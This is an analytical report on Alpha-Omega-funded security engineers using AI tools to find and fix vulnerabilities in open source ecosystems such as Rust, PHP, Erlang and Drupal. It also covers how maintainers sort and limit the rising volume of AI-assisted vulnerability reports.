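Two of the grant amounts are public, $250,000 each for FreeBSD and Perl. If all eleven recipients got that much for each six-month term, the two terms would cost $5.5 million, or 44% of the March grant. This is a rough guess, because OSTIF's six full-time researchers probably cost more, while Yser suggested in *Join the Fight* that about $50,000 could fund an engineer for a community as small as Erlang's.

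### From a list of packages to a published fix

An engineer first has to decide what to search. Ruby's team ranks its packages, called gems, by a formula that Ruby Central's *Security Engineers in Residence* sets out:

Priority = Criticality × (1 − Risk) × Maintenance

Criticality runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much other software depends on the gem. Risk also runs from 0 to 1, but 1 means safe, so subtracting it from 1 moves dangerous-looking gems up the list. Maintenance ranges from 0.925 for a healthy project to 1.25 for an abandoned one.

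A gem with a criticality of 0.9 and a risk score of 0.4 has a priority of about 0.50 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.925) if the project is healthy, and about 0.68 if its maintainers have left. An abandoned gem with a criticality of only 0.5 but a risk score of 0.1 has a priority of 0.56, which ranks it above the healthy gem.

Under the formula, a gem with a perfect safety score gets a priority of zero, no matter how many programs use it. The score is based partly on known vulnerabilities and publishing habits, which are poor guides to undiscovered flaws. AI tools found old flaws in OpenSSL even though it had been tested for years.

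Rust's engineer, Jacob Finkelman, built a database for the same purpose. According to the Rust Foundation's *My First Month as AI Security Engineer in Residence at the Rust Foundation*, it records each package's recent downloads and whether Rust's own released code depends on it. It also records whether the package uses "unsafe" code, for which the compiler relaxes some of its memory checks, or runs its own code while a program is being built. Another field lists scans other people are doing, which should reduce duplicates.

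For the next step, the scan, several teams use Scrutineer, a free tool from Alpha-Omega that applies AI models to a project's code and returns findings in a standard form. Volker Dusch, who leads PHP's team, wrote in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that the tool lets him adapt each scan's isolated environment to PHP, so that an agent can build and test a reproducer. Without this kind of feedback, he wrote, the reports would be drastically worse and need more cleanup. Finkelman scanned some Rust packages a second time after he and others had improved the tool.

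The Ruby team doesn't send a report until a person has confirmed the flaw, assessed its practical effect and judged it worth the maintainer's time. The team's first report was about Nokogiri, a library for reading web pages and similar documents. A specially written input could make part of the library hang and stall a server. Nokogiri's maintainers quickly confirmed and fixed the flaw, according to Ruby Central's *Strengthening Security for the Ruby Ecosystem* (2026).

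PHP's team worked differently at first. The maintainers who approached Dusch all offered to check findings themselves, so he concentrated on supplying reproducers and let them decide whether each finding was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or a mistake. He could cover more projects this way, but the maintainers had to spend their time on checking instead. The programme's description of the job has the engineer validate findings before passing them on. Leaving this to maintainers seems reasonable when they have volunteered, but it would be a bad default for a project whose only maintainer is already behind.

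The engineers' share of the repair work varies by project. Ruby's engineers suggest a fix where they can. The Erlang team checks proposed fixes and writes some of its own. For Node.js, Ulises Gascón puts every non-trivial security patch through a human review and a "blind" review by several AI models. "Blind" presumably means that the models do not see one another's verdicts.

Ruby Central has published the most detailed rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Its team opens a private advisory on the project's GitHub page or sends the details by encrypted email, and asks for an acknowledgement within about two weeks. It aims for a fix within 90 days but allows more time if the maintainer is making progress. If the maintainer doesn't respond to a report of a serious flaw, the staff who lead the programme can decide together to publish it after giving clear notice, but no single engineer can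 do so alone.

Rust's rules were less settled after the first month. Finkelman wrote that it was not always clear which bugs needed secrecy and which should go straight to a public tracker, and he asked readers for ideas. The Linux kernel's developers had been arguing about the same question since spring.

Finally, the engineer records the method so others can reuse it. Gascón plans to release more than 16 AI "skills", written instructions that guide a model through tasks such as acknowledging a report, reviewing a patch or reserving a CVE number. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reminds people who have just received a report, and may be alarmed by it, that "a report is not a breach".

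### One job, many versions

| Recipient | Funded people | Reported work |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | One, full-time | Scanned over 200 leading packages |
| PHP | One lead, later joined by a second engineer | Scanned over 300 packages in the first month, with nearly 100 public fixes |
| Node.js | One | Built more than 16 AI skills |
| FreeBSD | Three, part-time | Searches with AI, writes patches by hand |
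| OSTIF | Six, full-time | Working through about 450 reported issues |
| Erlang and Elixir | Three, equal to 1.3 full-time | Scanned 100 of the top 1,000 packages, leading to over 200 CVEs |
| Perl | Seven | Reducing a backlog and speeding up CVE handling |
| Eclipse | Two | One mainly triages reports, one builds AI scanning and triage systems |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the teams. Rust's figure counts packages scanned, and Finkelman reported only that "many" of the findings were valid bugs. PHP's figures cover later stages of the work. In his first month, Dusch spoke to 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of possible vulnerabilities. He counted fixes conservatively, recording only one when about 200 repositories applied the same correction through a shared template.

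Dusch had been unsure how many projects would ask for help with reports from strangers. Few did, and maintainers told him the reports had become much better and that they were checking them with their own AI agents. PHP itself was the exception, because people like to try new security tools on a famous project, and the complexity of a language's own code leads the tools to produce worse reports about it than about ordinary PHP libraries.

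By September, the PHP Foundation had used some of the grant to bring in Daniel Scherzer for a short term (PHP Foundation, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, 2026). He works on reports and patches that would make PHP itself harder to attack but do not concern vulnerabilities. Real but minor bugs of this kind now take up a lot of triage time elsewhere.

For Node.js, the grant mostly supports someone who was already working on the project. Wagar-Dirks wrote in *Announcing the Node.js AI Security Engineer in Residence* that Gascón was "already doing most of this work". He coordinated CVE numbers for the OpenJS Foundation, helped release Node.js and had completed an earlier Alpha-Omega engagement in 2025. He therefore needed no training, but his earlier work makes the grant's effect hard to isolate, because he would have done some of the same work without it, perhaps more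 slowly or in his evenings.

FreeBSD's engineers use AI models to find and analyse flaws but write every patch themselves. They started with the kernel and plan to move on to the programs that ship with it, then to the collection of outside software. The models cost the project nothing for its six months. Netflix agreed to help test changes, especially to the networking code, and NetApp and Verisign agreed to advise on where to search.

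Gordon Tetlow, a FreeBSD security officer, said in Kamdem's announcement that the money would let the volunteer team look for flaws instead of only answering reports. Pierre Pronchery, one of the funded engineers, joined that team and began by setting up a new ticket system and an experimental server for automated tests, according to Salvadore (2026), in *FreeBSD Status Report*. FreeBSD's $250,000 would have paid for less than 16 weeks of one outside specialist's work at the weekly rate Alpha-Omega paid for OpenSSL's audit in 2023.

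OSTIF's team works mainly on existing reports. Woeste's *Security Engineer in Residence (SEiR)* describes three senior and three intermediate researchers who focus on unusual cases and projects with little support. They call the effort Project V-LAT, after a type of firefighting plane. One of them personally reviews each of the roughly 450 issues to decide whether it is in scope, and checks any fix that came with it.

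This team reduces a backlog more directly than any of the others. At Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report, triaging that backlog would take 900 to 3,600 hours. Six people working 40 hours a week could finish in about four to fifteen weeks if no new reports arrived and they did no repairs.

### Erlang and Elixir, from one CVE to eighty

The related programming languages Erlang and Elixir share a package registry called Hex. In April, before there was a grant, Peter Ullrich spent an afternoon at a conference using $10 worth of Claude to search the registry's most downloaded packages. In under half an hour he found a critical vulnerability in decimal, a library that many database and payment packages use. Ullrich had no security experience, according to ancatrusca, who posted about the experiment on the Elixir forum.

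Ullrich then joined Jonatan Männchen, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's head of security, in a search of the languages' core software. The foundation published one CVE in January and 80 in August, according to its *Defending our ecosystem against AI threats* (2026). The foundation gives the growth rate as 60% a month, but going from one to 80 in seven months requires about 87% a month.

Much of the rise came from the foundation's own search, which found flaws already in the code, so it is weak evidence that Erlang software became less safe in 2026.

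By early September the funded team had scanned and triaged 100 of the top 1,000 packages, plus Erlang, Elixir and Hex. The findings split about evenly into vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and dead ends. The vulnerabilities led to over 200 CVEs, which implies roughly 600 findings in total. The team therefore discarded around 200 dead ends that a careless sender might have passed straight to a maintainer.

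The team didn't have enough time to check the findings. At four hours each, triaging 600 findings would take 2,400 hours, or about 46 weeks for 1.3 full-time people. They must have worked faster than that, and the foundation said the early pace "could not be sustained". The old system for handling reports also broke down under the load, so the team built Varsel, which lets more people help with a flaw while it is still secret.

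### The programme's totals

Alpha-Omega's headline figures for the whole programme are about 7,300 findings that engineers validated, triaged or remediated and about 2,500 engagements with projects. It also reports about 380 requests for support from maintainers and 570 guides, advisories and reusable workflows. All of these are six-month projections based on what the engineers told Alpha-Omega they had done during two-week periods. Alpha-Omega discloses this on its website and says the figures are "not audited totals".

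Six months contain thirteen two-week periods, so 7,300 findings is about 560 per period. If only one period was surveyed, an engineer who finished a large scan then and reported 50 more findings than usual would add 650 to the six-month total, because the projection multiplies each finding by thirteen. Averaging several survey rounds would reduce this effect, but Alpha-Omega does not state how many rounds there were or how many engineers answered. The first engagements have now run for six months, so it should be possible to replace the projections with actual counts.

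The total of 7,300 findings comes to about eleven a week for each engineer, which is plausible given the results from PHP and Erlang. It is harder to interpret, because "validated, triaged or remediated" covers both repaired flaws and discarded false alarms. If findings elsewhere split as they did in Erlang, only about 2,400 would be vulnerabilities, and fewer still would have been fixed.

Engineers engaged with projects over six times as often as they received requests for support, so they seem to have started most of the contact themselves, which fits Dusch's experience. Maintainers may need less help with triage than the programme's organisers assumed, or the most overloaded ones may not know whom to ask.

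Two recipients have rejected the number of findings as a goal. Ruby Central wrote that its work is not about CVE numbers, and the Eclipse Foundation wants to judge its engineers by trust, accuracy and practical reduction of risk. These aims are sensible, since a target for findings would reward the same behaviour that overwhelmed curl, but they are much harder for an outsider to check than a count.

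### Insiders on short contracts

The best argument for placing engineers inside communities is that a bug's severity depends on how people use the software. An outside firm can confirm that code crashes, but someone like Finkelman, who has worked on Rust's package manager since 2018, is more likely to know which programs would ever run that code. Maintainers also have reason to trust a colleague. Dusch reported only one negative exchange in his first month. An outsider reporting scanner results would probably have met more suspicion, and Ruby Central even had to publish instructions for checking that a message from its own team is genuine.

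Six months is a short time for this work. Finkelman spent much of his first month talking to people and deciding what to scan. Under Ruby's 90-day limit, a flaw that an engineer reports in the fourth month may still be private when the contract ends, and someone else must then take over a confidential case. The renewal eases this for now, but every team still has to plan for the funding to end.

In September, before its grant was due to run out, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation said "No one is coming to save us" and asked companies that use the languages to pay. It had also applied for a two-year grant. Dusch's job at the PHP Foundation includes planning for later funding. Perl's team argues that a shared team would cost large companies less than they spend now, because each privately maintains its own patches and watches the same advisories. It is setting up corporate sponsorship and exploring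 whether it could sell assurances that help companies comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

The programme also relies on very few people. Rust has one engineer. Gascón is the first person OpenJS projects call about a private disclosure and is also their CVE coordinator, so the grant gives more work to someone who was already hard to replace. Written methods help, but they do not transfer a maintainer's trust or the judgement to know when a model is wrong. Perl spread its grant over seven people, who according to CPANSec choose their own work within its scope. One person leaving should therefore disrupt the work less, though each person probably gets fewer paid hours.

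### Whether funded scanning adds to the queue

Every valid finding needs a repair, regardless of who funded the search. Yser reported that roughly half of the repositories scanned in the programme's early work contained flaws that needed triage and repair, and the Erlang team found vulnerabilities in nearly half of the projects it scanned. That team has yet to scan 900 of its top 1,000 packages. If those packages yield CVEs at only half the rate of the first hundred, there will be about 900 more CVEs. When Ullrich described his experiment, he had reported about twice as many flaws as maintainers had published.

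The programme adds to the queue, at least for a while. Whether it adds to a maintainer's own workload depends on how much of each case the engineer takes on. In the workload model, a SEIR who validates a finding removes most of the triage time, and one who also drafts the patch leaves the maintainer to review the fix instead of writing it. A SEIR who sends only a reproducer leaves the rest of the work to the maintainer.

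Anyone can repeat Ullrich's $10 search, so leaving the flaws unfixed would not keep them secret. The PHP Foundation makes a similar case for fixing even bugs that are not vulnerabilities, because other people's scanners will not report them once they are fixed.

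## Drupal's first five months with a funded security team

Drupal is a widely used open source system for building and running websites. Every Drupal site runs the same central code, called core, and sites add features by installing contributed modules, which other developers write and maintain. Drupal's volunteer Security Team coordinates fixes for both. It publishes each advisory with a date and a serial number, which makes Drupal one of the easier SEIR recipients for outsiders to follow.

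On May 19, 2026, the Drupal Association, the nonprofit that supports the project, announced a grant from Alpha-Omega to strengthen Drupal's security team, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Secures Alpha-Omega Grant for AI-Era Security Work* (2026). Work began in June under the name Drupal AI Security Initiative. The association wanted to test whether a part-time paid team, working alongside the volunteers, could protect maintainers from an expected surge in AI-assisted reports.

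### A part-time team instead of one full-time hire

The Drupal Association could have hired one full-time engineer, as the Rust Foundation did. Tiffany Farriss, the association's interim chief executive, argued in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that one engineer would probably produce findings faster than volunteers could review them. Someone other than the engineer who wrote a fix has to review it and mark it "reviewed and tested by the community". If an engineer wrote ten fixes a week and the volunteers had time to review four, 156 fixes would be waiting after six months.

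An earlier fundraising effort, Drupal 8 Accelerate, had taught the association that work moves faster only when money covers the whole process. It therefore split the grant among several people:

- Drew Webber scans code for flaws and writes patches.
- Greg Knaddison and Michael Hess triage reports and review patches.
- Neil Drumm works on Drupal.org, including the systems that build and distribute packages and updates.
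- Farriss and Tim Lehnen coordinate the work for the association.

Knaddison and Hess were already on the Security Team, and Farriss wrote that the grant helps subsidise work they would otherwise do as volunteers. Drupal therefore had reviewers who knew the code and had the team's trust from the start. But as with the Node.js engineer, they would have done some of this work anyway, so the grant probably added fewer hours than the list of names suggests, though paying them may keep them from burning out.

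The original grant had two phases of three months each. The team would spend the first, "Clarity", on understanding the problem and the second, "Attention", on fixing flaws and improving the process.

### The first six weeks

By late July the team had contributed to more than ten published advisories and CVE entries, filed over 30 issues, and resolved ten security issues. The grant proposal had promised eight resolved issues in six months, and the team passed that number in six weeks, which suggests that the target was too low. Farriss thought the counts were perhaps not the most interesting part. The association had expected to spend most of its effort finding and fixing flaws, but it was harder to adapt Drupal's process to a large number of AI-assisted reports, which were better than expected.

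One of the advisories, SA-CORE-2026-005, concerned a critical flaw in Drupal core. Drupal can store a PHP object, a bundle of data and behaviour, as text and rebuild it later. An attacker who controls the text can make the site build a harmful object. The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative* (2026) adds that the attacker needed permission to write through JSON:API, an interface that other programs use to change a site's content. The site also had to use an unusual type of field. Someone outside the project reported the flaw, and the funded team helped release a fix quickly.

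The team also searched for flaws itself. An AI-assisted review found a significant flaw in Drupal.org's own code, and the team fixed it outside working hours. Anthropic, one of the March donors, supplied AI tools that led to several of the team's findings.

The team also built tools for the volunteers to keep after the grant ends. It wrote five AI skills and rules for Opengrep, a fixed-rule scanner, with each rule aimed at one type of vulnerability. These rules complement AI search well because, once a model or a person has found a mistake in one module, a rule can check many others for the same mistake with very little extra work.

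Another tool labels each of about 40,000 old emails from the Security Team's mailbox with a type of flaw from a standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, and marks likely duplicates. The team can then search the archive when a new report resembles an old one. The tool uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so the emails don't have to go to an AI company. This is a sensible precaution because a security mailbox may contain working attacks or descriptions of unfixed flaws.

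Searching an archive of old emails can't show that two people have reported the same new flaw in the same week, the problem Linux kernel maintainers were struggling with. Farriss planned to look next at sorting and deduplicating reports as they arrive.

### From eight advisories a month to 106

The Drupal Association's *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026) reports that Drupal published more advisories from June to October than in the previous 30 months combined, an increase shown in the table. The association gives separate figures only for June, September and October, which leaves 48 advisories for July and August together.

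| Period | Advisories | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 30 months | 250 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 28 | 28 |
| July and August 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| September 2026 | 74 | 74 |
| October 2026 | 106 | 106 |

The number of advisories jumped in June, fell slightly over the summer and then roughly quadrupled by October. Monthly totals aren't perfectly comparable, because the Drupal Security Team schedules releases for Wednesdays and tries to avoid major holidays and Drupal's own conferences, which can push advisories into the next month. But September had five Wednesdays and October had four, so the calendar alone doesn't explain October's higher total.

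If each advisory took eight hours to fix, as in the workload model used earlier for OpenSSL, October's repairs would have taken 848 hours, compared with 64 in a typical month before June. That is a month of full-time work for nearly five people, not counting triage. Unless the average fix was much quicker, a small part-time team could not have done all of it, so module maintainers and volunteers must have done much of it.

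The rise continued after October. In early December, Drupal published 45 advisories covering 36 contributed projects, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Issues 45 Security Advisories Across 36 Contributed Projects* (2026). At the rate of early 2026, publishing that many would have taken more than five months.

### Mostly modules, and not always a fix

Nearly all the new advisories concern contributed modules. Drupal numbers its core advisories separately. It published number 4 on May 20 and number 16 on October 14, and did not publish the next until November. Core therefore accounts for at most 12 of the 256 new advisories, or less than 5%.

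Advisories for contributed modules also rose much faster than those for core. Core had four in the first five months of the year and up to 12 in the next five, at most triple the earlier number. If Drupal averaged eight advisories a month across core and modules in the first period, modules had roughly 36 then. They had at least 244 in the second, nearly seven times as many. The most likely reason is that more people had already searched core for vulnerabilities, while many modules had never had a careful security review.

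Many of the flaws are errors in permissions, which fuzzing tends to miss. For instance, the Scheduler module, which lets site editors set a time for publishing a page, didn't properly check who was allowed to change that time, so information could become public too early, according to the Drupal Security Team's *htmLawed* (2026), part of its public list of advisories. Twelve of the advisories in a batch of 16 on September 2 concerned ways around access controls. The DropTimes' *Drupal Issues 16 Contributed-Project Advisories, Including Five Critical Flaws* (2026) reports that some of the affected modules ran on only a handful of sites and others on far more. Each advisory counts once in the total, no matter how many sites it affects.

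The team published ten advisories on July 22. Five announced a fixed release, and the other five marked the module as unsupported and told sites to uninstall it (The DropTimes' *Ten Drupal Contrib Advisories Split Between Fixes and Unsupported Projects* (2026)). Notices of the second kind usefully warn people to stop using dangerous code, but they shouldn't count as fixed vulnerabilities, and sites that depend on the module have to replace it.

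### The queue moves to the release stage

The funded team covers the work from discovering a vulnerability to merging the fix into the project's code. For core, release managers then have to apply the fix to every version they still support, test each one, mark the exact code that makes up the release and package it for download.

This stage was already under strain before the grant. *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026) describes a round of security releases in November 2025 that required 39 changesets (separate sets of code changes) and was not ready until after 23:00 UTC, later than the scheduled window.

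Drupal core's release managers have since estimated in a public proposal that six advisories across seven supported versions could need up to 86 changesets, or slightly more than two per advisory for each version. The total could reach 94 if a component that Drupal relies on also needed an update.

A policy from 2011 explains much of the doubling. The maintainers build each security release from the previous release instead of the newest code. Sites then get the security fix with few unrelated changes, so the update is less likely to break anything. But the maintainers also have to reconcile the fix with the newest code, and conflicts arise when someone has updated a component or corrected a test in the meantime.

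The figure of 86 is an estimate for a hypothetical release, not a measured backlog. It also covers only core, which produced few of the 256 advisories. But every Drupal site runs core, so a delay there affects far more people than one in most modules.

WordPress, another system for running websites, has also seen reports rise. *The Core Security Initiative*, from WordPress, puts a better release process first among its planned improvements, with more automation and more thorough testing.

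### Less money and shorter support

Farriss warned in July that release management and security work both needed lasting funding from the Drupal community, not one-time support. *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain* (Abbas, 2026) reported that by November, maintainers faced more reports and shrinking funds for release management. The Alpha-Omega grant does not fill this gap, because the roles Farriss listed do not include a core release manager.

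The Security Team and the release managers responded by reducing what they support. Drupal normally publishes a minor release, which adds features within the same major version, about every six months. From 2027, minor releases will receive security fixes for eight months instead of twelve, except the last one of each major version, which will still get twelve. Major versions will keep at least four years of support.

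The maintainers expect the change to cut the work of adapting core security fixes to older versions by about 30%. If it cut the number of changesets by the same proportion, the hypothetical 86 would fall to about 60, still 50% more than in November 2025, when the releases were late.

The new schedule also makes more work for site owners. Until now, an organisation that upgraded once a year, on the day a new minor release came out, always had security support. Under the new schedule, it would go without security fixes for four months of every year, unless it was on the last minor release of a major version. Organisations that can't upgrade more often will be less secure, even if the maintainers produce each fix faster.

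The maintainers still have a good reason for the change. They warned in their announcement that delays in preparing fixes could give attackers with language models more time to develop attacks. Supporting many old versions causes some of that delay, which affects every site, including those that upgrade promptly.

Drupal is also trying to get more help from companies that sell Drupal services. In late October it tripled the contribution credit they receive for security work on core, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Triples Core Security Credits and Expands Sponsorship Recognition* (2026). Credit counts towards a company's standing as a certified partner, though a higher score does not guarantee a higher tier. The extra credit may encourage some companies to lend staff, but paying someone is a more dependable way to get a release out on a Wednesday evening.

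### How much the grant explains

Alpha-Omega says the initiative "successfully managed" the surge. The 256 advisories are good evidence that Drupal's process did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it kept up, because a count of published advisories does not include reports that were still waiting. The decision to shorten support, reported about a week after the October figures, suggests that core's maintainers were still under serious pressure.

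There is also no comparison group to show what Drupal would have published from June to October without the grant. Reports were rising elsewhere before the team began. In May, GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in its database, more than five times its usual monthly number, and still could not keep up (GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026)). Drupal would almost certainly have received more reports even without the grant.

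Some of the increase may come from the funded team, because it looks for flaws as well as handling other people's reports. It filed over 30 issues in its first six weeks, or about five a week. At that pace it would have filed around 110 by the end of October. Even if each had led to its own advisory, that would explain less than half of the 256. The real share is probably smaller, since some issues will have turned out to be ordinary bugs or duplicates.

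However, the team may not have kept to the same pace. Its second phase, which focused on fixing flaws, was due to start in September, just as the number of advisories began to rise sharply. The team may have finished its preparations and begun to clear a backlog, or more outsiders may have been finding flaws with better AI tools. Separating the two would require knowing who reported each flaw and when.

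The Security Team also promoted four provisional volunteers to full members in October (Drupal Security Team, 2026). They had already been helping during their trial period, so they may have done some of the extra work on advisories.

The case is more informative about how to design a grant. Farriss's prediction that review would limit progress more than discovery soon proved correct, and paying reviewers from the start was a reasonable response. The trouble at the release stage, which the grant did not cover, supports the same reasoning. Other ecosystems could learn from this without knowing how many of the 256 advisories the team made possible.

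### More advisories and safer sites

The web company Digital Matters argued that Drupal's larger batches of advisories reflect a change in how people find flaws, according to The DropTimes' *Digital Matters Links Larger Drupal Advisory Batches to AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026). This is more plausible than a decline in code quality, because the code is unlikely to have become many times worse within a few months. However, the rise in advisories does not show that sites became many times safer.

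Administrators sometimes have very little time to install a fix. On May 20, Drupal fixed a highly critical flaw that let attackers insert commands into the databases of sites using PostgreSQL. By May 22, people were already trying to exploit it, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance* (2026).

On November 18, Drupal published an advisory for a flaw in core's installer that could let an attacker reinstall Drupal and take over the site. Attackers were using it on live sites by the evening of November 19, according to a report cited in the Drupal Security Team's *Drupal core* (2026). Another advisory on the same list describes a weakness that attackers can exploit only in combination with a separate vulnerability. The monthly total counts both advisories equally, although administrators had about a day to deal with the first and could reasonably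 have left the second for later.

With some of the December fixes, an administrator who promptly installed the new version but did nothing else could still leave old exports of the site's database exposed to attackers.

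## How projects sort and limit incoming reports

Besides paying reviewers, as Drupal did, a project can try to reduce the number of reports that need review. Josh Aas wrote in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that AI-assisted reports now usually describe a real bug, but often misjudge its severity or whether anyone could exploit it. The paper was published by ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates for websites. A clear statement of scope can now help more than rules against invented bugs, which have little effect on reports like these.

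### Stating what a project is for

On October 8, 2026, Alpha-Omega published *Reducing slop LLM reports by documenting your project's intended use case*, a post by Jacob Finkelman, Rust's security engineer in residence. Finkelman advises maintainers to write one sentence about what their project is for and what it is not for, which they and AI scanners can use to judge whether a finding matters. He adds that a rough sentence is better than none, and that a formal threat model can come later.

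Suppose a small library reads the settings file that developers ship with their own program. An AI scanner builds a settings file with 100,000 nested brackets that reproducibly crashes the library, and the scanner's owner reports a vulnerability. Without a statement of use, the maintainer has to work out who could supply such a file, and may then have to argue about it with the scanner's owner.

Now suppose the documentation says the library is for settings files written by a program's own developers, not for files from strangers. Anyone who can replace the settings file can already change the program, so the crash is at most an ordinary bug. A scanner that reads the documentation may drop the finding, and if the report arrives anyway, the maintainer can close it with a link to that statement. But if the library copied a password from a normal settings file into a public log, that would still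 be a vulnerability.

The statement does not protect developers who ignore it and use the library on files that strangers upload. A maintainer could also define the project's scope so narrowly that it excludes common uses. A scanner may also fail to take the statement into account, as happened with curl's documentation.

In its summary of the post, Alpha-Omega promises a drastic reduction in noisy reports, but there seems to be no published measurement of the effect. Scanning the same packages with and without the sentence and comparing the findings would be an easy way to measure it.

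A written threat model serves the same purpose in more detail. Ulises Gascon and his colleagues included one in the security process they built for Express, a web framework for Node.js, in 2024, and they brought that process to Lodash in 2025. Lodash still closes nearly all its reports, so the threat model has evidently not stopped people from sending them. It probably helps maintainers more when they reply, because it gives them a ready explanation for rejecting a report. In his guide for Alpha-Omega, Gascon treats rejection as a normal outcome, as long as the maintainer explains why.

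### Asking for a reproduction

Many projects want a reproducer before they investigate. The best evidence on this comes from Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026). *Copilot or Culprit?* covers nearly 121,000 bug reports that 101 open source projects received from January 2024 through September 2026. One AI model labeled how people had used AI in each report and whether maintainers confirmed the bug. A second model repeated the labeling, and people settled the disagreements. These were public reports of all kinds of bugs, so the results may not fully apply to private vulnerability reports.

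Reports whose senders had used AI to reproduce or test the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, after allowing for the project, the date and other features of the report. A report that otherwise had a 50% chance of being valid would have a 69% chance. Reports whose senders had used AI to diagnose the problem had 1.42 times the odds, while using it to write the report made no significant difference. Reproduction may not be the cause of the higher odds, since real bugs are easier to reproduce than imaginary ones, but maintainers can still use it to decide which reports to read first.

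Maintainers also need to check the reproducers. In a small sample, they rejected 23.53% of the reproducers that senders said they had made with AI, compared with 5.14% of the others.

A reproducer can also run perfectly and prove very little, as many of those sent to Lodash do. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by a developer who writes as defnull, describes findings that depend on conditions the AI tool made up. In his checklist, he asks reporters to demonstrate the whole attack under realistic circumstances or give real examples of how the necessary conditions could arise. Maintainers shouldn't assume conditions that the reporter can't explain.

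Requiring a reproducer is fair because it no longer takes an honest sender much effort. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that building one used to be a really complicated part of the work and is now "just a prompt or two". But a reproducer is therefore no longer a sign of effort, and maintainers need an isolated environment to run a stranger's code safely.

### Rules on AI use

In 2025, curl began asking people who submitted reports about their use of AI. The answers are now of little use to its maintainers. By October 2026, according to Stenberg, the project had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. He judged this mostly from the reports' language and length, so he may have been wrong about a few.

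Liu and colleagues also found no significant difference in validity between reports that involved AI and other reports. But when AI had discovered the bug itself, the share of reports that maintainers confirmed was about 11 percentage points lower than for reports with no known AI involvement. Maintainers did not reject significantly more of these reports, and 62% had no clear verdict, so an unconfirmed report was not necessarily wrong. Both comparisons may be inaccurate because reports from people who hid their use of AI were counted as having no known AI involvement.

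Some rules are mainly about communication. In August, Nelson (2026) explained in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* the new rules that five Rust teams had adopted for the language's main repository. They cover people who use a language model to find issues and then post them there, and people who quote a model directly. Nelson's reasons were that polished work no longer shows effort or understanding, and that people who copy text back and forth between a model and a maintainer waste the maintainer's time.

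Others want stricter limits. In comments collected by the Rust Project, Jieyou Xu suggested banning all AI help with bug reports, and said that reports in broken English or the reporter's native language would be easier to work with. Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, wants reports cut down to what a person observed. His list, reposted by Willison (2026), consists of the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error.

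Data from Liu and colleagues give some support to Ronacher's list. A report had lower odds of being valid when it left out the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug or the conditions that trigger it. The odds fell most when it did not identify the affected component, an item not on Ronacher's list. A ban on AI prose would probably not remove more bad reports than good ones, but it would save reading time. Stenberg complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long, and he would like a person to write at least the first paragraph.

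Such bans can also discourage people with something useful to report. In *I want your own words*, the maintainer seanmonstar (2026) says he doesn't want to read AI-written reports, but he concedes that something may be broken and that AI may make it easier for someone to report it.

### Limits on who can report

A project can also filter reports by sender. Under a reputation threshold, it accepts reports only from people with a record of valid reports, or reads those people's reports first. This is quick because nobody has to read a report to apply the threshold, and services such as HackerOne already keep reputation scores.

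A reputation threshold can let false reports through and block valid ones, as two earlier cases show. The person who sent curl the false WebSocket report had a decent record on HackerOne, so a moderate threshold would have let it through. Peter Ullrich, who found the critical flaw in Erlang's decimal package, was new to security and presumably had no record. Thresholds rely on a person's history to predict the quality of their next report, and AI tools have weakened that link.

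The bluntest option is to close the channel. Curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026, and Liu and colleagues report that HackerOne and Google also suspended some of their submission channels. At a conference in July, Ronacher said in answer to a question from Theocharis that Pi, his company's open source coding agent, automatically closes almost all outside issues and proposed changes (Theocharis, 2026, *The LLM Critics Are Right. I Use LLMs Anyway*). He added that people shouldn't be discouraged, because "the human will always shine through". A person's contribution can only stand out this way if someone still looks at what the system has closed.

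Ignoring reports is a much worse idea for security than for new features. Stenberg rejects it for curl because many reports describe real problems that leave users exposed, regardless of how the problems were found. He and some colleagues also sell support for curl, and their contracts with some customers require them to ship secure releases.

### AI that helps with triage

Maintainers are also starting to use AI to handle incoming reports. The share of maintainer replies that involved AI rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.40% in 2026, according to Liu and colleagues. A triage agent typically reads a new report, compares it with older ones, searches the code and suggests a verdict. Some can also run the reproducer.

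Researchers have built several such tools. *TianoForge* (2026) describes one for TianoCore, a firmware project where undisclosed AI-assisted reports had damaged maintainers' trust in the bug tracker. The tool looks for invalid and duplicate reports, predicts how urgent each report is and picks a developer to handle it. *IssueLighter* (2026) describes a tool that also gives reasons for judging a report invalid, drawing on a study of 257 invalid reports from three Python projects. Maintainers can check a judgment much faster when it comes with reasons.

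The tools' accuracy depends heavily on the task. Liu and colleagues used a model to separate bug reports from feature requests and questions. Three reviewers checked 500 of its labels and agreed with all of them. Rating severity is much harder. The usual method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose version 3.1 combines eight judgements, such as whether an attacker needs an account. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) cites a test on over 31,000 CVEs in which GPT-5, now an old model, got about 79% of these judgements right on average. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 15% of CVEs (0.79⁸).

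Models' errors in rating reports are probably not independent. *Narratives Mislead* tested eight models on 240 bug bounty reports whose ratings the software vendor and the researcher had agreed on, and found that the errors followed patterns. Averaging scores from several runs of the same model would therefore not remove them. A project that knew the pattern could correct for it, but would first need its own past ratings for comparison.

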